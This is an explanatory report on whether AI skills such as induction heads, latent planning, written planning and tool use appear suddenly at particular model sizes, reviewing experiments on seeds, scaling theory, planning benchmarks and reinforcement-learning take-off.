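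### Why finding the right place takes so long

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one, a small transformer receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. A head that attends to only two of the three is no more useful than one that attends to none, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Training therefore has little to reinforce until the head attends to all three. The loss stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly as the model learns each output bit.

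When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right positions, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. The hard part was finding the right bits, since adding them up is easy. In another artificial task, the model had to attend to a small group of neighbouring cells in a longer sequence. Lengthening the sequence multiplied the wait before the model made progress, and at the greatest length no model made progress in 10,000 steps. A similar bias cut the wait to about 100 steps at every length.

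The waiting time also depends on the network's design. An MLP-Mixer learned the three-bit task about ten times faster than a transformer, although it did worse on the neighbouring cells. In a small experiment with four seeds, training on artificial data before ordinary text made some language skills appear earlier, though not the numbered lists. A threshold for these skills would therefore shift with the architecture and the training data, even at a fixed model size.

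### Induction heads and grokking

Researchers had already seen attention heads form suddenly. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If the text so far is A B C A B, an induction head finds the earlier token that came straight after a B, which is C, and makes C more probable as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, for each token, which token came just before it.

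According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, induction heads formed in those models between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which Olsson and colleagues measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

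They also altered the network so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is stronger evidence than removing a head from a trained model, which shows only that the model depends on that head once trained.

A model can improve suddenly without every part of it changing suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads gradually became induction heads, and that their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

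Grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, shows a similar mismatch. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks soon answered the practice problems correctly, but their accuracy on new problems stayed near chance until it rose sharply much later. Nanda and colleagues found that such a network adds using trigonometric identities, and they measured the parts of this method in copies saved earlier in training. The parts had grown gradually while accuracy on new problems stayed flat. Accuracy jumped when the network came to rely on the general method and lost its memorised answers.

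Grokking does not explain what happened in the Pythia models, because they lacked the skill on their training text too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale language training. But models can make hidden progress without memorisation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that go through their training data only once. They gradually build up useful internal features while doing badly on practised and new problems alike, then suddenly master the task.

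If the mechanism behind a skill also forms early in large models, developers might detect it before the skill shows in behaviour. So far, nearly all the evidence for early signs comes from researchers who first studied the finished mechanism and then traced it back through copies of the model saved during training.

### One size, two outcomes

The smaller Pythia models show that the random seed can determine whether a model learns a skill at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* examines this effect with many more runs. In one experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs doing well and another doing badly.

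The most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular model size. The share of runs that got past 20% accuracy rose much more gradually with size, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly became possible. The researchers interpret such a step as the minimum capacity needed to learn the skill. Most runs succeeded only in larger models, so a typical run can start to improve at a size well above the one where the skill is first learnable.

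This could mislead an ordinary scaling study. Suppose models of five sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill, and a laboratory trains one of each. There is a 57% chance that every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. The chart would then show a jump, even though the odds rose steadily with size. Another laboratory using different random seeds might well find the jump at a different size.

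These findings are awkward for both sides of the dispute over emergent abilities. Sceptics such as Schaeffer and colleagues expected many jumps to disappear under a continuous score. But in the addition experiment, the two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in each answer. A sceptic could object that scoring an answer by its worst token favours a split between flawless and flawed answers. The researchers defend this score by arguing that errors are rare, so averaging over all the tokens would hide failures.

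A test on larger language models avoids that objection because it uses ordinary loss. The researchers took Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and trained each version on news mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most versions scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some still scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or higher. In the 10% mixture, the loss on exam questions was also clearly bimodal, while the loss on the training text formed one smooth cluster.

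Resetting part of a trained model takes less compute than training it again from scratch, but it may not give the same spread of results. The skill that separated the clusters was also mostly the ability to answer in the right format. This experiment therefore gives little evidence about sudden gains in knowledge or reasoning.

In these experiments, a model may have a skill below the apparent size threshold or lack it above that threshold. This is a problem for those who believe in emergent abilities, who often speak of the size at which a skill appears. Size and training data both change the probability of learning. In the Qwen experiment, a version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached guessing level or better on the same 10% mixture that had produced split results in the smaller version. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* discusses work by Snell and colleagues, who found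 that extra training on a task can bring out the ability in smaller models. Those models may already have had the capacity but seen too few examples.

Larger models do not always learn the intended skill, either. In a test of English grammar, models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, here "does", to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, here "doesn't". Models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

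It is still unclear how much luck matters in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports another comparison across seeds, in which van der Wal and colleagues found that capabilities generally appeared at similar stages of training, though some runs differed substantially. One possible reason for the contrast is that averaging over many questions hides variation between runs that is visible on single prompts.

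### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why models' overall loss falls smoothly even if they learn skills suddenly. It assumes that prediction depends on a very large number of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. The overall loss averages over all of them.

A hypothetical model needs 100 skills, each for 1% of its predictions. It trains on 100 billion tokens and learns each skill within its own window of 1 billion tokens, with the windows scattered at random through the run. Testing a single skill would show it going from absent to complete in 1% of the run, but measuring the average across all skills every 5 billion tokens would show about five more learned each time, sometimes three and sometimes seven. A chart of that average would look like a slightly uneven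 slope and would not show when any particular skill was learned.

In the full model, Michaud and colleagues rank skills from most to least used and assume that the *k*th is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1), where *α* is a positive constant. If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed, and the network learns the most frequently used skills first, the loss that remains after *n* skills is proportional to the total frequency of the skills not yet learned. That total is roughly proportional to *n*^−*α*, so the loss roughly follows a smooth power law even though each new skill lowers it in a jump.

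Across the first six Pythia models tested, average loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.083. In the simplest version of the theory, the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would have ten times as many skills. But the loss that learning can remove would be only about 17% lower, because most of the new skills are rarely needed. A regulator who watched the overall loss would see little sign of the new skills.

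In the model, when a skill is learned also depends on how often it occurs in the training text. If an AI system needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, it needs twice as much text to learn one that occurs half as often. Developers can make a skill appear earlier by adding examples of it.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial set of 500 odd-or-even problems, some much more common than others. Networks learned each problem suddenly and at a different time, and the average loss followed a power law. Language models fit the theory less neatly, because the loss dropped at one model size on some tokens in ordinary text but improved at several sizes on most. The researchers suggest that most predictions draw on many skills. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since enough hidden jumps could add up to almost any smooth curve.

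*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the theory's idea of separate skills but reports that the original model usually underestimates the exponent for training time, which describes how fast loss falls as training continues. Researchers still use the theory's basic idea. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. Its explanation is that repeating the same text does not supply new rare skills.

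### How far this reaches towards agentic capability

These experiments involved copying strings, continuing lists, adding numbers, forming questions and answering exams in the right format. None tested planning, tool use or persistence. The largest model in the seed experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest GPT-3 model of 2020. Baherwani and colleagues consider it an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated capabilities.

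If useful patterns are harder to find in longer texts, skills that depend on them might arrive late and suddenly. This could matter for agents, which often have to find one relevant line in a long record of earlier steps. But Baherwani and colleagues studied long sequences using artificial tasks with fixed positions, while an agent has to find information by its content. They caution that content-based patterns may behave differently.

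Even if large models do learn separate skills suddenly, the effect on agentic capability would depend on how tasks combine those skills. If a task needs ten skills and fails if any is missing, the model will succeed only once it has learned the last one, so success may appear suddenly. If each skill merely makes success more likely, performance will rise in many small steps. A broad test of agents contains many tasks that need different combinations of skills, so the average score could rise gradually even if the model became able to do individual tasks suddenly. There would also be no reason for the model to learn the skills behind planning and those behind persistence at the same time.

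Chance would be harder to study in the largest models, because companies seldom train them more than once. If chance affects whether large models learn hard skills, as it does with long addition in small models, a rule based on size would cover some models that lack a given skill and miss others that have it.

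## Planning in larger models

The sudden learning of attention patterns in small models is weak evidence of how planning arrives, because copying a string or adding two numbers needs no plan. A language model can plan by writing out the steps before it acts on them. It can also choose something it will output later without writing anything down, which researchers call latent planning. Anyone can check a written plan by reading the output, but researchers have to look inside the network to find a latent one.

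### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how latent planning changes with model size. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, requires that the model's internal representation of a word cause the model to output that word later, beyond the very next token. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation also cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for the planned one.

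A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. That would be forward planning. But the example fails the second condition, because the model would have written "is" anyway, so planning to say "Austin" did not change the words before it.

Both conditions are about causes because earlier studies often relied on prediction. Researchers trained a small program to guess a model's future words from its internal activity, and took success as a sign of planning. By that standard, a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would also be planning, because its later words are predictable from its current activity.

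The main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 such descriptions, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately.

The tests covered Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five were right more than 80% of the time on nouns that need "a". On nouns that need "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", the 4-billion model did better, the 8-billion model did better still, and only the 14-billion model was right more than 80% of the time.

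When given the right article, the smaller models usually produced the expected noun, so not knowing the noun doesn't explain their failures. In a related test, a model reads that there were five dogs and four of them left, and has to continue with "is 1" or "are 1". The small models subtracted correctly but wrote that there "are 1 dog".

### Editing the plan

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the plan itself using transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for accounting became active at the word "is", before "a" or "an" had appeared. It activated other features that raised the probability of "an".

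They then set a model's planning features to zero where it had answered correctly, and performance on the "an" sentences got worse. Where it had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and performance on those sentences improved drastically. Neither change had much effect on the "a" sentences, presumably because a model can get those right by defaulting to "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

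The boost also worked on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests they have the same mechanism in a weaker form. These two models had far fewer active planning features when they failed on "an" sentences than when they succeeded. The smallest models seldom had any active, and the largest had many whether it succeeded or failed.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the accounting feature could simply be associated with the word "an", with no planning involved. They boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that only a direct association could have an effect. The effect was much weaker, and the boost hurt about as often as it helped. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the planning features played a similar part.

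### Rhyming couplets

Choosing an article requires looking only one word ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku planned further ahead when writing a rhyme. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model often ended on "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the model end on a word that did not rhyme, such as "green", by injecting that word.

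The example is persuasive, but Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence is a few cases from one proprietary model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce them.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually planned little, starting the second line without regard to the rhyme. As that line neared its end, features that mark the approach of a line's end made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it needed.

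Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switch to a new rhyme in roughly 40% of cases, so these models plan forward. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the lines the models wrote after this change, along with the original lines, and removed the last word from each. The models then completed both sets while still being steered towards the new rhyme. They produced it about equally often in both, so the wording of the altered lines had not made the new rhyme more likely.

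Some circuits in the larger models contained features for a particular upcoming word, for instance "night" just before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer ordinary prose, only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs included the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding phrase. The proportion that adapted the phrase grew with model size, but even the larger models seldom planned more than a few words ahead.

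Maar and colleagues used a simpler method to test 23 open models, and reported latent planning even in models as small as 1 billion parameters. They took the average difference in internal activity between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, and added it at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. Before steering, one couplet's second line was "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

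Both teams tested Qwen-3 models, so the disagreement is largely about what counts as backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, had the model complete what was left, and counted planning if it supplied the original rhyme more often than chance. Even a slight bias in the wording towards that rhyme is enough to pass. Hanna and Ameisen looked for an advantage while the model was still being pushed towards the new rhyme, and a strong push could hide a small contribution from the wording. Models reach the threshold at 1 billion parameters on one reasonable test but have not reached it by 14 billion on another, so it is a poor candidate for a natural threshold.

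### A threshold or a slope?

Recall for "an" goes from zero at 1.7 billion parameters to above 80% at 14 billion, about eight times the size. Models between these sizes have intermediate recall, and the interventions suggest that they already have part of the mechanism. The increase looks like a threshold if one leaves these models out.

Hanna and Ameisen recorded only the word each model ranked highest, and this all-or-nothing scoring also makes the rise look steeper. An increase in the probability of "an" from 40% to 60% can change a model's answer from wrong to right.

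The choice between "is" and "are" is better evidence of a jump. On sentences that require "is", the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance and the 8-billion-parameter model scored perfectly. That is a large change for a doubling in size, but with only one trained model of each size, the difference could be due to the random seed.

Even if that jump is real, it occurs at a different model size from the rise on "an". In Spanish, where the model has to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, recall of "la" improved with size but never exceeded 60%. The results also depend on training. The figures above are for versions of Qwen-3 trained further to follow instructions. Versions without that training did somewhat better on "an" from 1.7 billion parameters up, but none reached high recall on "is". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, learning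 common and useful cases first. That fits the idea that models learn frequently used skills earlier, and it means there is no single size at which a model starts to plan.

They also suggest why planning comes late. During ordinary text training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the noun, so it never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, may encourage planning more.

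### How many steps fit inside the model

An agent has to plan over several steps, and *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many steps a model can work out without writing them out. The puzzle is a star-shaped graph, with several equally long branches from a centre. The model is given the connections and a target at the tip of one branch, and has to name the first node on the path from the centre to the target. All branches look alike from the centre, so the model must trace the whole route internally. With five branches, a random guess is right one time in five.

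Xu and colleagues counted a model as able to plan at a given depth if its score was very unlikely to come from guessing. A tiny transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan three steps deep. Qwen3-32B, with 20,000 times as many parameters, learned five, and so did GPT-4o. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, managed seven from a few examples in the prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. (OpenAI did not offer further training of that model, so seven may understate what it could learn.)

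Each model failed abruptly beyond its own limit. Models trained on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models trained on five-step problems could solve some problems with up to eight steps. The models had the capacity for longer problems but could not discover the method by training on them, because training rewarded only correct final answers, not partly correct searches.

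Earlier work by Saparov and colleagues shows how much planning depth depends on training. They trained small transformers on a mix of easy and hard problems, so that the models could learn short routes first and then extend the method. These models planned at least 15 steps ahead, further than GPT-5.4 did in the later experiment. Inferring planning depth from model size would therefore rank these systems in the wrong order.

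Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty of planning. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write the route backwards from the target, the models solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. Deep planning in current agents therefore probably depends mostly on what they write.

### Plans written out in words

The usual tests of written planning come from automated planning, a branch of computer science. A task has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions that must hold before it can be used. In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a robot hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A program can check every step of a plan, so nobody has to judge whether the plan sounds sensible.

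*PlanBench* (2022) turned such tasks into a benchmark for language models. In its early results, GPT-4 was the stronger of two models but still fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the logic of the puzzle but renames the actions and relations so that a model cannot rely on training text about blocks.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) used 600 problems with three to five blocks to compare ordinary language models with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The best ordinary model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved 62.6% of the standard version, and no ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised version. The preview version of o1 solved 97.8% of the standard version and 52.8% of the disguised one.

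When the models are ordered by release date, scores on the disguised puzzles jump. The jump is hard to attribute to scale, because OpenAI had changed the training method and disclosed little about the model. The smaller o1-mini solved 56.6% of the standard puzzles, fewer than LLaMA 3.1's 62.6%, but it solved 19.1% of the disguised ones, while LLaMA 3.1 solved at most 3.5%. Which of the two plans better therefore depends on which version one considers the proper test.

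Later reasoning models also make size look less decisive. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, with 32 billion parameters, does very well on the paper's own sets of ordinary and disguised Blocksworld puzzles. Successful answers to the disguised ones typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of written reasoning. Other open reasoning models of moderate size did poorly on them, so long chains of reasoning don't guarantee success either.

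The original *PlanBench* problems are now easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld without outside help, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. Across four *PlanBench* tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% and the older, smaller GPT-5-mini about 77%. This odd ordering may reflect how much written reasoning each model used. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because each run had 50 problems per task and another language model marked the answers.

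Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, also updated in 2026). They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. They then replaced all the names with random strings and ran the tasks again.

| System | Tasks solved | Solved with names replaced |
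|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Among OpenAI's models, the rise from 20 to 205 tasks looks like a jump, and Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains it. Models from other companies fall in between, though a wide gap remains between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the weakest reasoning model in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains even with the names replaced, which may have helped it. In the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names.

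All-or-nothing scoring may also explain part of the gap, since some valid plans exceed 200 steps. If errors were independent, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would raise the success rate on a 200-step plan from 13% to 82%.

Planning well also requires recognizing when a goal cannot be reached, and models have improved more slowly at this than at finding plans. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it identified 27 as impossible. In more than half of the cases, it produced a full plan that could not work.

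*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower rate, under 10%, in tests of four models. These included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older lightweight model, so the result does not describe the best current systems. The paper's comparison between planning and acting is more useful. When a model had to submit a whole plan at once, the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When it had to carry out the actions one at a time, and an impermissible action ended the attempt, the best set-up solved 40%.

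The models did worse as agents than at writing plans, even though an agent can read the task, make a full plan and then execute it. The agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and most of their failures came from trying actions whose preconditions were not met. Performance differed more between models than between the prompting methods and agent designs built around them. That gives some support to drawing a line between models, but a score for written plans would overstate what the same models do as agents.

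### Sharp limits on harder tasks

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied how agents lose track of their surroundings. They kept the model fixed and made the task harder. In their main test, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers. They varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions linked each part of the task to the current state, and ran 100 attempts at each of 16 combinations.

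With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent always succeeded when the state had size 5. At size 10, it succeeded less often as the number of conditions increased, and at size 20 and above it always failed. A finer search put the boundary near size 14.

After every step, the agent wrote down its estimate of the current state, and a simulator recorded the true state. In 78% of the failed runs near the boundary, the agent's record became badly inaccurate before it attempted its first invalid action, typically two steps before. The record's average accuracy fell from 84% three steps before that action to 39% by the time of the action.

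Song and Cai argue that a steady accumulation of errors would produce a gentler decline, and a rough calculation supports them. The agent succeeded in all 100 attempts at size 5, so its true success rate at that size is probably at least 97%. If each extra item added the same independent risk of failure, the rate at size 20 would be at least 0.97⁴, or about 89%, but the agent scored zero. The risk per item must therefore grow as the load increases. The limit of 40 steps per attempt may explain part of the drop, since larger puzzles may need more moves. Song and Cai also chose this puzzle for the main test partly because success had fallen steeply in a pilot. Navigation and tool-use tasks showed a similar change from success to failure, but the boundaries had different shapes.

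A steep fall of this kind shows how one model performs as tasks get harder. The continuity argument is about how the limit changes from one model to the next. Suppose a given model solves puzzles of size *c* half the time. Its success rate might fall along a steep S-shaped curve as puzzle size passes *c*. If better models have gradually higher values of *c*, each model has a sharp limit, but neighbouring models don't differ much.

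Such curves also explain why a benchmark can suggest a threshold between models where none exists. If better and better models attempt a puzzle of one fixed size, success will jump when *c* passes that size. With a larger puzzle, the jump comes at a more capable model, as it does with longer sums in arithmetic.

Song and Cai estimated the limit at 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini. A puzzle of size 12 would separate Llama-3 from the other three, while one of size 17 would separate GPT-4o-mini from the rest. All four should pass at size 5 and fail at size 40. Where the line falls between these models therefore depends on the puzzle size chosen for the test.

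The order of the four models also fits poorly with the paper's claim that stronger models reach the boundary later, since GPT-4o-mini is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o. The limits may depend on how well each model suits this agent design, which uses a fixed format for recording the state.

Only the limits themselves could provide evidence of a real line between models. If researchers tested many models of one family at closely spaced sizes and the values of *c* fell into two groups with nothing in between, that would be a jump in planning ability that did not depend on the choice of puzzle. Four models from three companies cannot show such a gap. Measurements of time horizons, which estimate how long a task each model can complete, cover many more models.

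## Tool use and what reinforcement learning adds

The planning results point to no particular model size, but there is a reported figure for tool use. *Toolformer* (2023), by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reported that language models start to benefit from tools at around 775 million parameters. The models tested are now old and very small, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. Later work shows how much it depended on the training and the test.

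### The threshold at 775 million parameters

Schick and colleagues gave their models a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation program and a question-answering system. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and an input in the middle of its text, and the software inserts the result there. If the text says that 400 of 1,400 people passed a test, for example, the model can call the calculator, get 0.29 and write "29%".

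The researchers wrote only a few examples for each tool, showed them to the model, and had it insert possible calls into a large collection of web text. They ran the calls and checked whether each result helped the model predict the next few words. They kept a call only if seeing it with its result lowered the model's loss on those words by more than a set amount, compared both with seeing no call and with seeing the call without its result. In a sentence giving the length of the Nile, asking the question-answering system for that length cut the loss by 2.08, which made the next words about eight times more probable on average. In a sentence about hospital patients, a pointless division of 85 by 23 slightly raised the loss. The model then trained on the same web text with the useful calls left in.

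The main model was GPT-J, with 6.7 billion parameters. Before the training, it scored 7.5% on one set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards it scored 40.4% with tools and 14.8% with tool calls blocked, so most of the gain came from using the calculator. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools, scored 14.0%.

To test the effect of model size, Schick and colleagues repeated the training on four GPT-2 models with 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters, using only the calculator, the search engine and the question-answering system. The two smallest models generally scored about the same with and without tools. Tools helped from 775 million parameters upwards, and still helped a great deal at 6.7 billion. Wikipedia search also helped the small models, and Schick and colleagues suggest this is because it is easier to use. The threshold they proposed therefore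 does not hold for every tool.

The measured benefit from tools also depended on a software setting. A model normally writes the token with the highest probability. Under that rule, the trained GPT-J called a tool on 8.5% of one set of web questions and scored 19.3%, compared with 18.9% without tools. For their main results, the researchers had the software start a tool call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most probable tokens. GPT-J then called a tool on every question and scored 26.3%. Under the normal rule, a model almost nine times larger than the supposed threshold would have appeared to gain almost nothing from tools on these questions.

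Schick and colleagues also measured a much narrower kind of tool use than a current agent's. Their models could make only one call per question, so they could not pass one tool's result to another or rephrase a failed search.

### Training a small model past a larger one

In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed how much training can change the relation between model size and tool use. They started with small models that already followed instructions and made two copies of each. One copy, the generator, wrote practice tasks, each with a user's request, a list of tools and the correct tool call. The other, the solver, tried to produce that call.

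Reinforcement learning adjusted both copies. The generator's reward for difficulty was highest when the solver succeeded in between a quarter and three quarters of eight attempts. The solver earned partial credit for choosing the right tool, naming the right inputs and filling in the right values. After three rounds, the researchers tested the solver on five benchmarks that check whether a call is correct. These are the average scores for the Qwen2.5 models:

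| Parameters | Before Tool-R0 training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.47 | 30.57 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.85 | 47.84 |
| 3 billion | 43.97 | 48.50 |

The 0.5-billion model with this training beat the 1.5-billion model without it, doing better on three benchmarks, tying on one and doing worse on one. (The smaller model's five printed scores actually average 31.09, which doesn't change the comparison.) A regulator who set a pass mark of 27 would have classed the smaller model as a tool user and the larger one as not. Before the training, the 3-billion model led the 1.5-billion one by 19 points, and afterwards by less than one.

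Toolformer measured whether tools improved a model's answers, while these benchmarks check only whether the call is correct, so the scores do not directly contradict it. Still, a model well below 775 million parameters learned to write many correct calls. Size may matter more as training continues. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended the training to five rounds, the smaller models peaked around the third, but the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end.

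### Less ready to look for a tool

A model that can use a tool may still not look for one. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tests this with a game set in a vault with 9 to 11 locked doors. Examining a door produces a key to a random door and a shard of some type. The model can keep examining doors until it has every key, or combine the right two types of shard into a machine that supplies the key to any door. With ten doors, the first, slower method takes about 39 actions on average, and the model is allowed 47.

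The researchers split the chance of success, *S*, into parts:

*S* = *C* × *R* × *E* + *G*

Here *C* is the chance that the model ever holds the right shards, *R* the chance that it builds the machine once it holds them, *E* the chance that it wins after building the machine, and *G* the chance that it wins without building it. Larger models generally won more often, and *C* and *E* generally rose with size, but *R* fell. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

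A second test isolated this readiness. Models had to do long division and could call between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names. One tool gave the answer, and the rest returned "no result". The results for Qwen3.5 were as follows:

| Parameters | Tool calls per attempt | Chance of finding the working tool | Same chance when told that one tool works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
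| 4 billion | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 27 billion | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Without the hint, overall success rose from 46% for the smallest model to 88% for the largest. The largest model solved 157 of 180 problems by hand, and the smallest solved 35. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues conclude that capable models stop exploring because they can do the work themselves. That choice seems sensible here, since the instructions set a strict token budget and gave no reason to think a tool would help. One sentence of encouragement raised the largest model's chance of finding the tool from 2% to 60%, so the 2% reflects a lack of inclination more than a lack of ability.

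The explanation fits the older Qwen3 family less well. Its 8-billion-parameter model found the working tool 93% of the time and its 32-billion-parameter model only 6%, but the larger model stopped trying tools without having a better method, since it solved none of the problems by hand. The researchers had switched off written reasoning in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, so models that reason before acting might behave differently.

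A test of unprompted tool use would rank the 2-billion-parameter model above the 27-billion-parameter one, but a test with the hint would reverse the order, which complicates setting a threshold.

### Learning from groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning usually works from the model's own attempts, so it has nothing to reward until one of them succeeds. This makes sudden learning more likely.

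A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Acikgoz and colleagues also used. The model makes a group of *N* attempts at the same problem, and each attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the simplest version, the training algorithm gives the attempt a score called its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_N)/*N*

The algorithm makes the steps in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 15/16 and each failed attempt gets −1/16. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is one reason to favour tasks that a model gets right about half the time, as Tool-R0's generator does.

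If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that a group of *N* attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* at one in a thousand and 16 attempts, that is 1.6%, so more than 98% of groups provide no learning signal. Once a few successes have raised *q*, more groups contain a success, which raises *q* further. A rarely tried behaviour can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. The point where it starts to spread is called take-off.

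### The key and the hammer

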